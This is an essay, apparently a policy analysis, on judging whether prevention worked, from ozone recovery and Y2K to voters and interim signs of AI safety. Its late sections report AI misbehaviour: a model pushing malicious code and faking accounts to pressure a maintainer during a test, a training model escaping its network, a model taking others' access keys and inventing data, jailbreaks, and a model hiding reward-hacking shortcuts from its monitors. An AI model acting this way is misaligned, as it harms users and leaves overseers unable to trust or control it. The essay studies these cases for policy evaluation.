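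In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tested whether natural variation could explain the later recovery of the Antarctic ozone. They used a method from climate research for finding the pattern a particular cause should leave, and examined how the trend varied by month and altitude. The lead author's summary, *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, attributes the pattern mainly to falling emissions and reports 95 per cent confidence that natural variability alone did not produce it.

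However, chemistry can't predict what governments and companies would have done without the treaty. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) also assumed growth of 3 per cent a year, and calculated that the world would have lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. That growth rate is modest, since McKenzie and colleagues put the actual rate in the 1970s and 1980s at 3.7 to 4 per cent. But Chipperfield and colleagues think it quite unlikely that emissions would have kept growing until the middle of this century without some political response as the damage became obvious. The estimate for 2011 is more believable than the one for 2065 because it assumes only 24 years of inaction.

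Ozone measurements are stronger evidence for the treaty than estimates of lives saved, which need further assumptions about how people behave in the sun and who gets cancer. A UN panel's 2020 update, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

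### The Year 2000 problem

The evidence is more disputed for the Year 2000 problem. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. To calculate the age of someone born in 1970, such a program would subtract 70 from 00 and get −70. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these programs before 1 January 2000. Few serious failures followed, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the experts had exaggerated the danger.

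Unlike ozone depletion, the Y2K bug allowed comparisons between places that had prepared heavily and places that had not. Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the United States and Britain, and many small firms had done almost nothing, but they had no serious trouble either. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that for many systems, repairing failures as they occurred would have been enough.

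He could be right even if the repairs worked. In a hypothetical case, one firm spends $10 million on repairs and has no failures, while a similar firm spends $1 million and has three failures that cost it $200,000 each. The first firm averted three failures, but it spent $10 million, while the second firm's repairs and failures together cost $1.6 million.

Defenders of the repairs answer that the comparison is unfair because countries that prepared less were often less dependent on computers. They also used software that American companies had already repaired, and those that started late could copy other people's methods and concentrate on vital systems. A small firm that did nothing may have received its repairs in an ordinary update. If so, the second firm in the example avoided trouble partly because others had paid for repairs, and the experience of such firms can't show what would have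 happened if nobody had prepared. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had worked on the problem, still insisted twenty years later that the danger had been real.

Engineers could confirm that the Y2K flaws were real by setting a test computer's clock forward and watching programs fail. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield that missed one such error gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. Nobody could test how far failures would spread between companies or how quickly people would repair them, and the dispute is mostly about those two questions. The lack of major disruption in Italy and Russia, which had prepared less, makes the forecasts of general collapse hard to believe. It also suggests that some of the money spent on preparation was wasted, but it can't show how much, because the less prepared countries also benefited from some repairs.

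### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed flaws in it in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 Calif, a team of security researchers, used AI to help develop working attacks. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months secretly supplying fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. Details leaked the day before, and many specialists expected a wave of break-ins.

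SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described tens of thousands of attempts but no widespread exploitation and no publicly reported victim as of 26 October. However, Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had left decoy servers unpatched and recorded 35 successful attacks on them.

The decoys are untreated cases, which an AI policy rarely has. They show that attackers could use the flaws and were trying to. But Karimi deliberately chose settings that made an attack easy, so nobody can extrapolate from his 35 successes to the number of break-ins the repairs prevented on real servers. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which draws on another company's decoys, lists 209,276 attempts by 28 October and only two successes, both by the same attacker.

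Those numbers suggest that repairs explain little of why the first days were quiet. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) attributes the quiet to the lack of a public attack that worked reliably on a standard installation. CrowdSec, which sells protection against attacks, compares the case with an earlier flaw, React2Shell, for which the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second and sixth days. For PHP, new addresses held steady at about 130 a day over the weekend. If most attacks failed even against unrepaired servers with standard settings, repairing such a server made little difference that week.

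It could still have mattered a great deal later. The security firm Trail of Bits had a private attack that its chief executive said worked under normal conditions, and criminals might have built one too. The months of secrecy may also have helped by leaving them less time to build it. Whittaker, who admits he had expected mass break-ins, credits the secrecy but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Nobody has a comparison case for the secrecy, because the foundation couldn't reveal the flaws to only some criminals.

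The lack of reported victims was also misleading. On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described an attack that the security company Dream had observed on 25 October. The attackers, who probably had links to China and help from AI, found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 promising targets and took over 25. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government. On 26 October nobody had reported a victim, but anyone who concluded that the flaws had harmed nobody would have been wrong. Counting attempts would also have misled them, because one skilled group did more damage than hundreds of thousands of clumsy requests.

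Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the industry had overreacted to this flaw and others found by AI. The answer seems to depend on the system. The emergency was real for owners of the vulnerable firewalls. Ordinary websites were in less danger that week than people had feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that by 30 October nobody had broken into a site that ran on WordPress, a popular program for building websites. But website owners didn't know this on 21 October, and repairing a server is usually cheap compared with losing it.

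### What makes averted harm knowable

The ozone estimates rest on a causal model that scientists could check against observations. The Year 2000 problem had comparison cases, though the repairs had spread to many of them. The PHP attacks were numerous and similar, and researchers could partly measure them with decoys. Strength in one of these features can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, there was no unprotected ozone layer to compare with ours, but scientists understood the chemistry well enough to make estimates without one.

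Bayesian evidence about a policy accumulates much faster when the harms it targets are common. Suppose criminals using AI would break into an average of 100 hospitals a year without a policy and 50 with a policy that works. If the break-ins are independent of one another, a year with 50 of them is more than four million times as likely under a working policy as under no policy. One year of data would therefore be enough to tell whether the policy works, which would take centuries if the harms were rare catastrophes.

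A fall in hospital break-ins from 100 a year shows how many a policy averted only if someone knows that there would otherwise have been 100. They might have fallen to 50 anyway because hospitals bought better software, and more data won't reveal this unless there are similar hospitals that the policy didn't cover. Even then, the comparison can mislead, because attackers move to unprotected hospitals. Suppose a policy protects half of a country's hospitals, and each half used to suffer 50 break-ins a year. Afterwards, the protected half suffers 20 and the other half 70. Comparing the halves suggests that the policy averted 50 break-ins, but the total fell only from 100 to 90, because 20 of the 30 break-ins that disappeared from the protected half moved to the other half.

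### Which AI harms qualify

The table applies these conditions to four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Causal model | Untreated cases | Many similar events | Can anyone estimate the averted harm afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong automated decisions about benefits | Good | Offices that don't use the system | Yes | Yes |
| AI-assisted fraud and break-ins | Partial | Decoys, unprotected firms, other countries | Yes | Roughly |
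| AI-assisted biological attack | Partial | Hardly any | No | Only for some steps |
| Human extinction through loss of control | None that people agree on | None | No | No |

A safeguard's effect is easiest to measure when the harm is wrong decisions about benefits. Officials can check a sample of decisions by hand, and a government can introduce the safeguard in some offices before others and compare their errors. If such a safeguard had protected the Dutch families whom the tax authorities wrongly accused of fraud, its defenders could have shown roughly how many families it helped. Fraud and break-ins are also common, but criminals change their methods and many victims don't report them, so the estimates will be rougher.

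Researchers can study some of the steps that lead to a biological attack. A randomised trial can show whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, and a test can show whether a safeguard withholds that help. Neither can show how many people would have tried to start an epidemic, so a government could learn that its policy made an attack harder without learning whether the policy prevented one.

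Loss of control meets none of the conditions. Nobody has a theory of it comparable to ozone chemistry, and there is no second human population without the policy to compare with ours. Smaller incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, may be early versions of the same event, but establishing that would require a theory. Defenders of a policy against extinction can still argue that it was a good bet, but neither they nor critics who call it a waste of money can cite the absence of a catastrophe as evidence.

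The policies whose results people can check tend to be those that least need good results to justify them. A safeguard for benefits decisions imposes fairly small burdens, and a parliament could justify it without claiming that it had averted a disaster. A permanent ban on powerful models would need a much stronger justification, but its defenders could hardly ever show that it had averted a disaster.

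The thirteen-day limit on GPT-5.6 falls between these extremes. Suppose unrestricted access carried a 20 per cent yearly chance of a major attack. The chance of one within thirteen days would then have been about 0.8 per cent, so there would almost certainly have been no attack in that period, with or without the limit. The months after 9 July are more informative, because anyone could then use the model. If criminals achieved little with it, the limit probably averted little, unless network defenders had used the thirteen days to fix vulnerabilities that the criminals would have found.

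## How voters judge prevention

Researchers can sometimes use satellites or decoy servers to estimate how much harm a policy averted. Voters have far less evidence, yet the argument from results depends on their judgment. If experts claim authority because their results are good, someone has to be able to notice when the results are bad and take that authority away. In a democracy, voters are supposed to do this through the politicians they elect.

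### The loop of reward and punishment

Take the imagined board that Congress sets up to stop AI models from helping criminals attack hospitals. The feedback should work like this:

1. The board delays some models and clears others.
2. Citizens see how often criminals shut down hospitals.
3. They work out how much of this is the board's doing.
4. They vote for or against the politicians who support the board.
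5. Those politicians renew, change or end its mandate.

Voters can judge a bus service reasonably well by its results, because passengers know whether the bus came. When an AI safety board prevents harm, citizens see only that nothing happened. To credit the board, they would need to know what would have happened without it, and a quiet year is weak evidence of that. The politicians who created the board may also have left office by the time its work pays off.

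Voters hear about failures much more easily than successes. If criminals use a model that the board cleared to shut down forty hospitals, everyone will hear about it, and outcome bias will make the board's decision look worse than it was. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) argues that even rational voters who never blame a politician for bad luck can change their votes after a disaster, because it gives them a chance to learn about the politician. For example, a flood can show voters how well the mayor maintained the levees, which they wouldn't find out in a dry year.

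### What American voters rewarded

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares US government spending on natural disasters with how people then voted. It uses results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, along with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief is money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, while preparedness is money spent beforehand, for example on flood control. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

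Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself across elections, because a county on a hurricane coast gets more relief than one in the desert and may also vote differently for other reasons. They controlled for national swings, the county's recent damage and its previous vote.

An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Each extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and even at the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the party only about 0.12 points.

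Yet preparedness was a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value in three steps:

1. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles rose by 1 per cent, damage in the following cycle fell by about 0.105 per cent.
2. Nationally, 1 per cent of that spending was $6.7 million and 0.105 per cent of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in one cycle.
3. Protection lasts but wears out, by an assumed 6 per cent a year, and future savings count for less, at an interest rate of 4 per cent. The savings in successive four-year cycles are then worth about $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on today, which adds up to about $15.

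The figure is rough, because statistical error in the first step alone allows anything from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. Healy and Malhotra also warn that another dollar would probably save less than the average dollar did, because governments tend to start with the most urgent projects.

### Why preparedness won no votes

The evidence counts against some obvious explanations. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief spread over three years, whereas it should have had a larger effect if voters had short memories. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, as they should have if the problem was that they credited the wrong president. Large projects won no more votes than small ones.

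The clearest pattern was that direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief that met shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore have been rewarding the payments rather than relief in general. The data can't show whether they would also reward direct payments for preparedness, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals. A restriction on an AI model is very different from a direct payment, because a few companies and their customers lose something definite while everyone else gets a little more safety that they can't see.

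A disaster can make prevention popular, at least for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Experts had warned about California's levees before Katrina. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller, but it still looks large.

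Governments can also try to make prevention visible. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra stress that other differences between the counties could explain this. President Bush's administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound region. The programme later got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

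### How rational voters could punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show with a mathematical model that fully rational voters could behave in much the same way. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Politicians know better than voters how likely a disaster is, and therefore whether prevention is worth the money.
2. Some politicians are corrupt and profit from prevention projects, so they would spend on prevention even when it is pointless.
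3. Voters see the spending but not the need for it or the motive behind it, so the spending makes them suspicious.
4. They would therefore vote out a politician who spent more on prevention.
5. Politicians who want to keep their jobs spend too little, even when they are honest and know that the danger is real.

Voters in this model know they are getting less prevention than would be good for them. They still re-elect their politicians at very high rates, because a politician who spends little gives them no reason for suspicion.

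To illustrate the third and fourth steps with invented numbers, suppose that 20 out of 100 mayors are corrupt and that each town has a 30 per cent chance of needing a new levee. Honest mayors build a levee only when the town needs one, and corrupt mayors always build. Then 24 honest mayors and all 20 corrupt ones build, for a total of 44. A mayor who builds has a 45 per cent chance of being corrupt, compared with 20 per cent for an unknown challenger. Voters therefore have good reason to prefer the challenger, even though 30 of the 44 towns needed their levee.

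Relief doesn't create this problem. After a flood everyone can see that people need help, so honest and corrupt mayors both provide it, and doing so gives voters no reason to suspect a mayor of corruption.

Officials who restrict an AI model are in much the same position as the mayor. They may have alarming test results that the public can't see, but they may also gain from the restriction, for instance by getting a bigger budget or helping a favoured company. Trahan expressed this kind of suspicion by complaining that the administration was choosing GPT-5.6's customers company by company. If voters can't tell the two motives apart, they may reasonably distrust officials who are right about the danger.

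A model like this shows that rational voters could punish prevention, but not that American voters reasoned this way. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, points out that most studies of real elections measure votes after a disaster, when voters can hardly doubt that prevention was needed. This weakens the first step as an explanation of those results, though people who have just lived through a small flood may still not know whether a larger one is likely enough to justify a levee.

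Hartmann tested a related explanation, that voters doubt whether prevention works. He chose southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Interviewers asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. The candidates differed at random in whether they had tried to prepare for the flood, whether they had tried to provide relief, and whether each effort had worked. Respondents gave more credit for trying to provide relief than for trying to prepare. But they valued preparation that had worked about as much as relief that had worked. They also seemed to become more willing to reward preparation after seeing several cases in which it succeeded.

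These voters apparently expected prevention to fail rather than objecting to it. Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained their low expectations. However, his respondents knew how corrupt the candidates were and how likely a disaster was, so the experiment removed the uncertainty that Gailmard and Patty's model depends on. The interviewer also told them whether the preparation had worked, which nobody could truthfully tell voters about a policy to prevent human extinction.

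### What people say they want

When asked directly, most Americans support spending on prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. At that ratio, preparedness would receive about $3 million of the $100 million.

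Bechtel and Mannino also told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the amount they gave to preparedness by about $5 million. Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference. More patient people were somewhat more willing to invest in preparedness.

Another of Bechtel and Mannino's questions is less encouraging for anyone who wants voters to judge results. It described a dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million on a river that floods once every ten years, with the price randomly set at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was about 63 out of 100 at $14 million and 68 at $2 million, so cutting the price to a seventh raised support by less than five points. People seem to like the idea of a dam without paying much attention to whether it is good value.

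*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), published in the April 2026 issue of the Journal of Politics, found still stronger support for prevention. Its surveys covered 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Reading arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only a little. The 2023 survey gave similar results, so the answers were probably not just a reaction to Covid-19.

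They also asked respondents how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had or hadn't increased spending on prevention or relief. They told respondents that the increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention spending and by 1.5 points with relief spending.

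To check that people meant what they said, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures on preparing for natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. At general elections, voters approved nine of the eleven that legislatures had put on the ballot (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of measures on all subjects that legislatures put forward over a similar period. With so few measures, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 per cent. The comparison suggests that prevention is about as popular as other proposals, but can't show that prevention is more popular.

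### Whether the surveys contradict the elections

The surveys contradict one conclusion that Healy and Malhotra drew from the election results, that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but not the results themselves. Every respondent who judged the imaginary governor knew what the governor had spent on prevention. Few real voters know what a president has spent on it, partly because journalists cover floods more than flood control. Voters who want prevention can therefore fail to reward it because they haven't heard about it.

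Politicians may make this worse by misjudging the public. State legislators think voters care more about relief than preparedness, according to research summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. A legislator who believes this has little reason to pay for a levee or advertise one.

Ignorance may not be the whole explanation. Healy and Malhotra found no reward even for the largest projects, which voters should have been more likely to notice, but without data on news coverage they couldn't test this explanation properly. The governor experiment also left out most of what affects a real election, such as the state of the economy. People who would reward prevention when considering it alone may forget it when they are worried about their jobs.

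Better information would not fully repair the loop either. Respondents gave the imaginary governor more support for spending money on prevention without being told whether it had prevented anything. A governor who had built useless levees would have gained just as much support. Broad support of this kind can give experts permission to try, but neither they nor anyone else can tell from it whether they are succeeding.

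Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the study, thinks officials should feel emboldened. He says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the harm it is meant to prevent. An AI agency could meet the last two conditions fairly easily, but showing that a restriction isn't wasteful is much harder because that depends on the harm it averts.

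Voters may not know which experts deserve credit for prevention. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, suggested that the field's lack of generally recognised experts matters. Tali Mendelberg, a co-author of the study, replied that such experts exist and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency may be the best known. Few voters could name anyone at the American centre that tests AI models, so they would have trouble rewarding its staff even after an obvious success.

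### Accepting decisions without seeing results

People who can't see the results of a policy may still accept it because of how experts made it. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg described international organisations to people in four countries, varying the information about each organisation's procedures and performance. Both affected whether people saw the organisation as legitimate, so neither was simply a substitute for the other.

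In an experiment, researchers can tell people that an organisation performs well. An AI agency that deals with rare disasters can't honestly claim to know that it performs well, so it depends more on its procedures to win acceptance. But acceptance won this way is only perceived legitimacy, as with online censorship in China.

Procedures can also address the suspicion in Gailmard and Patty's model. UConn Today describes a laboratory experiment by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and her colleagues, in which groups of five students received real money and had to prevent simulated disasters. The researchers tested whether different institutions could increase support for prevention when leaders might personally benefit from the policies they backed, and concluded that institutions that constrain leaders help people prevent disasters. In the example of the mayors, if an auditor stopped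 corrupt mayors from profiting, they would have no reason to build useless levees, and voters would no longer have to treat a new levee as a bad sign. A rule that barred AI officials from working for the companies they review might help in the same way, even if nobody learned how many attacks the officials had prevented.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. A government that slowed AI down could cite the poll as evidence that it was doing what citizens wanted, which would support its input legitimacy. The poll is not evidence of output legitimacy, because people can approve of a policy without knowing whether it will solve the problem. It also does not show support for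 any particular restriction, since someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might still object to the limit on GPT-5.6.

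## Interim results that can be observed

Defenders of expert AI policy have a good reply to the problem of unseen prevention, which is that voters can judge an AI safety body by its interim results. These are observable effects that defenders take as signs that harm has become less likely. For example, people can count the flaws the body found in new models and check whether the developers fixed them, even though nobody can count the attacks it averted. Voters who judged the body this way wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe, or for two centuries without one.

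Doctors can't observe the strokes they prevent either. They have judged treatments by interim results for decades, often successfully but sometimes with terrible consequences.

### Blood pressure and extra heartbeats

A trial of a drug to prevent strokes can take years, because most of the patients would not have had a stroke even without it, but their blood pressure may fall within weeks. Blood pressure is used here as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials with 613,815 participants and found that lowering systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual figures, by 10 mmHg cut the risk of a stroke by about 27 per cent. When a patient's pressure falls, a doctor therefore has good reason to think that the risk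 of a stroke has fallen too, although nobody can know whether that patient would have had one without the drug.

In the 1980s extra heartbeats looked like an equally good indicator. Heart attack survivors who had many of them were more likely to die, and doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, tested two of these drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Although the drugs improved the indicator, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died over an average of ten months, more than twice the death rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 died.

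*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) explains how this can happen. An indicator may predict the harm without being on the causal path to it. For example, smokers with stained fingers get more lung cancer, but cleaning their fingers won't prevent it. Or the indicator may be on the path, but the treatment also affects the harm in some other way, as when a heart drug removes harmless extra beats but occasionally sets off a fatal rhythm. Changing the indicator has to change the harm, and the best way to check this is to run trials that measure both.

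AI policy has many indicators but hardly any such trials. Testers can often measure how much a policy changes an indicator. To estimate f, the share of the danger that the policy removes, they also need to know how much that change affects the harm. Someone might eventually measure this for common crimes, but nobody can measure it for human extinction, so defenders of a policy meant to prevent extinction have to argue for the connection step by step.

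### Dangerous abilities found before release

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The company began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools, and kept many of the model's training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules.

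The warning was useful because OpenAI acted on it. A test result protects nobody by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Some of its tests cover steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Ministers are better informed because of this work, but the figures measure the models' growing ability and don't show whether any government has acted on it.

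A clean test result is harder to interpret than a warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a model inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests. Suppose that one model in ten would cause a disaster, and that a test catches 60 per cent of those models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that a model would cause a disaster is about 4 per cent. In the earlier example with a $20 million restriction and a $1 billion disaster, restriction was worthwhile when the chance of disaster was above 2 per cent, so this model would still be too dangerous to release.

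### Safeguards that take longer to break

AISI's most quoted figure, which concerns biological weapons, is how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak when they pose as attackers. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later.

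The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is accurate for those two systems in one of the best-defended areas. But basic, widely available attacks worked on other recent systems, and AISI's experts eventually broke every system they tested.

AISI can claim some credit for the progress. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* acknowledges that government tests helped the company improve its tools against misuse. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relays the companies' statements that government researchers found unknown flaws and attack techniques. AISI also found almost no relation between a system's capability and its resistance to attack, so safeguards seem to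 improve only when somebody works on them. The companies might have done that work without government tests, though, since they have their own reasons not to help terrorists.

A safeguard that takes longer to break should stop some attackers, but fewer than the test suggests. UK AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a beginner to use. Attackers can also switch to an open model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. In late 2025 such models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

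Suppose 100 people a year ask a closed model for help with a biological weapon. The old safeguard lets 80 of them through and the new one lets 10 through, a fall of almost 90 per cent. But if 50 of the 70 extra people it stops get the same help from an open model, 60 people still get help, and the total has fallen by only a quarter. AISI makes the fairly modest claim that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay misuse and give people time to prepare other defences.

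### Flaws found and fixed

In 2025 CAISI found a way to attack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's researchers combined several weaknesses and used the agent itself to help find them. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This is about as good as an interim result can be. A working attack on a product gives criminals a way to harm its users, and the repair blocks that attack. The repair also caused very little disruption, since no hospital had to go without a tool for two weeks. The benefit still depends on whether criminals would have found and used the same flaws, which was also uncertain for the PHP flaws.

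The number of repairs doesn't show how many flaws remain, but two teams can estimate this by searching independently and comparing what they find. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some of the fish in a lake, catching a second batch and counting how many have marks. Suppose the American and British bodies each find 20 flaws in a model. If 10 of these are the same, each team has apparently found about half of the total, so there are about 40 flaws and 10 are still unknown. If only 2 are the same, each has found about a tenth, so there are about 200 flaws and 162 are unknown. The developer could announce 38 repairs in the second case and only 30 in the first, although the second model is much less secure. Even these estimates are probably too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both teams tend to find the easy ones.

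Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic object to the lack of standard methods between the two bodies. Their complaint is reasonable when the aim is to compare the safety of different models, but some variety is useful for finding flaws, because teams that search in different ways will probably find more between them.

### Incidents reported

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases that the company published on 16 September, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and invented earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. OpenAI promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Speed matters because other developers can fix the same problem only once they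 know about it.

The number of incident reports is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one year and reports 10 per cent of them. The next year it has only 50 and reports 60 per cent. Its reports triple, from 10 to 30, while its incidents fall by half. A government that punished the company for the increase would give it a reason to hide the next incident.

California's law and the EU's AI Act require developers to report serious incidents to officials rather than to the public, so the public still depends largely on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of rules, applies its risk procedures to released models and covers internal models only in some cases, where they might get around human oversight. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for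 the Hugging Face break-in, so an incident record limited to released models would have omitted the most serious incident of the year.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that during a cyber test in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, and AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. Still, testing dangerous models creates some danger, which assessments of the policy should take into account.

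Because AISI investigated the incident, other developers can learn from it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies. Test results are a weaker guide to real use when a model suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

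### Training stopped

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out how the company controls its models from training to release. One of its examples is an escape on 20 September, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. A model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Automatic monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and blocked the route in two independent places.

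The company has since built a faster switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds, counted from the decision to intervene. On 20 September, more than two hours passed between the first human check and the stop. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, the new switch would have saved little of it.

Outsiders can also compare the September response with OpenAI's August announcement that staff would be expected to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If that rule covered the September escape, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin. A published standard is useful because people can see when a company falls short of it without knowing whether any harm would have followed.

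People can also observe how much computing power monitoring uses, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of the amount used by the work being monitored. Monitoring may also become less effective. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening.

### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

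Google described the clearest case of an indicator failing on 13 October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Models in training sometimes earn a good score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, and monitors can read it. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, while shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, which on its own would look like progress.

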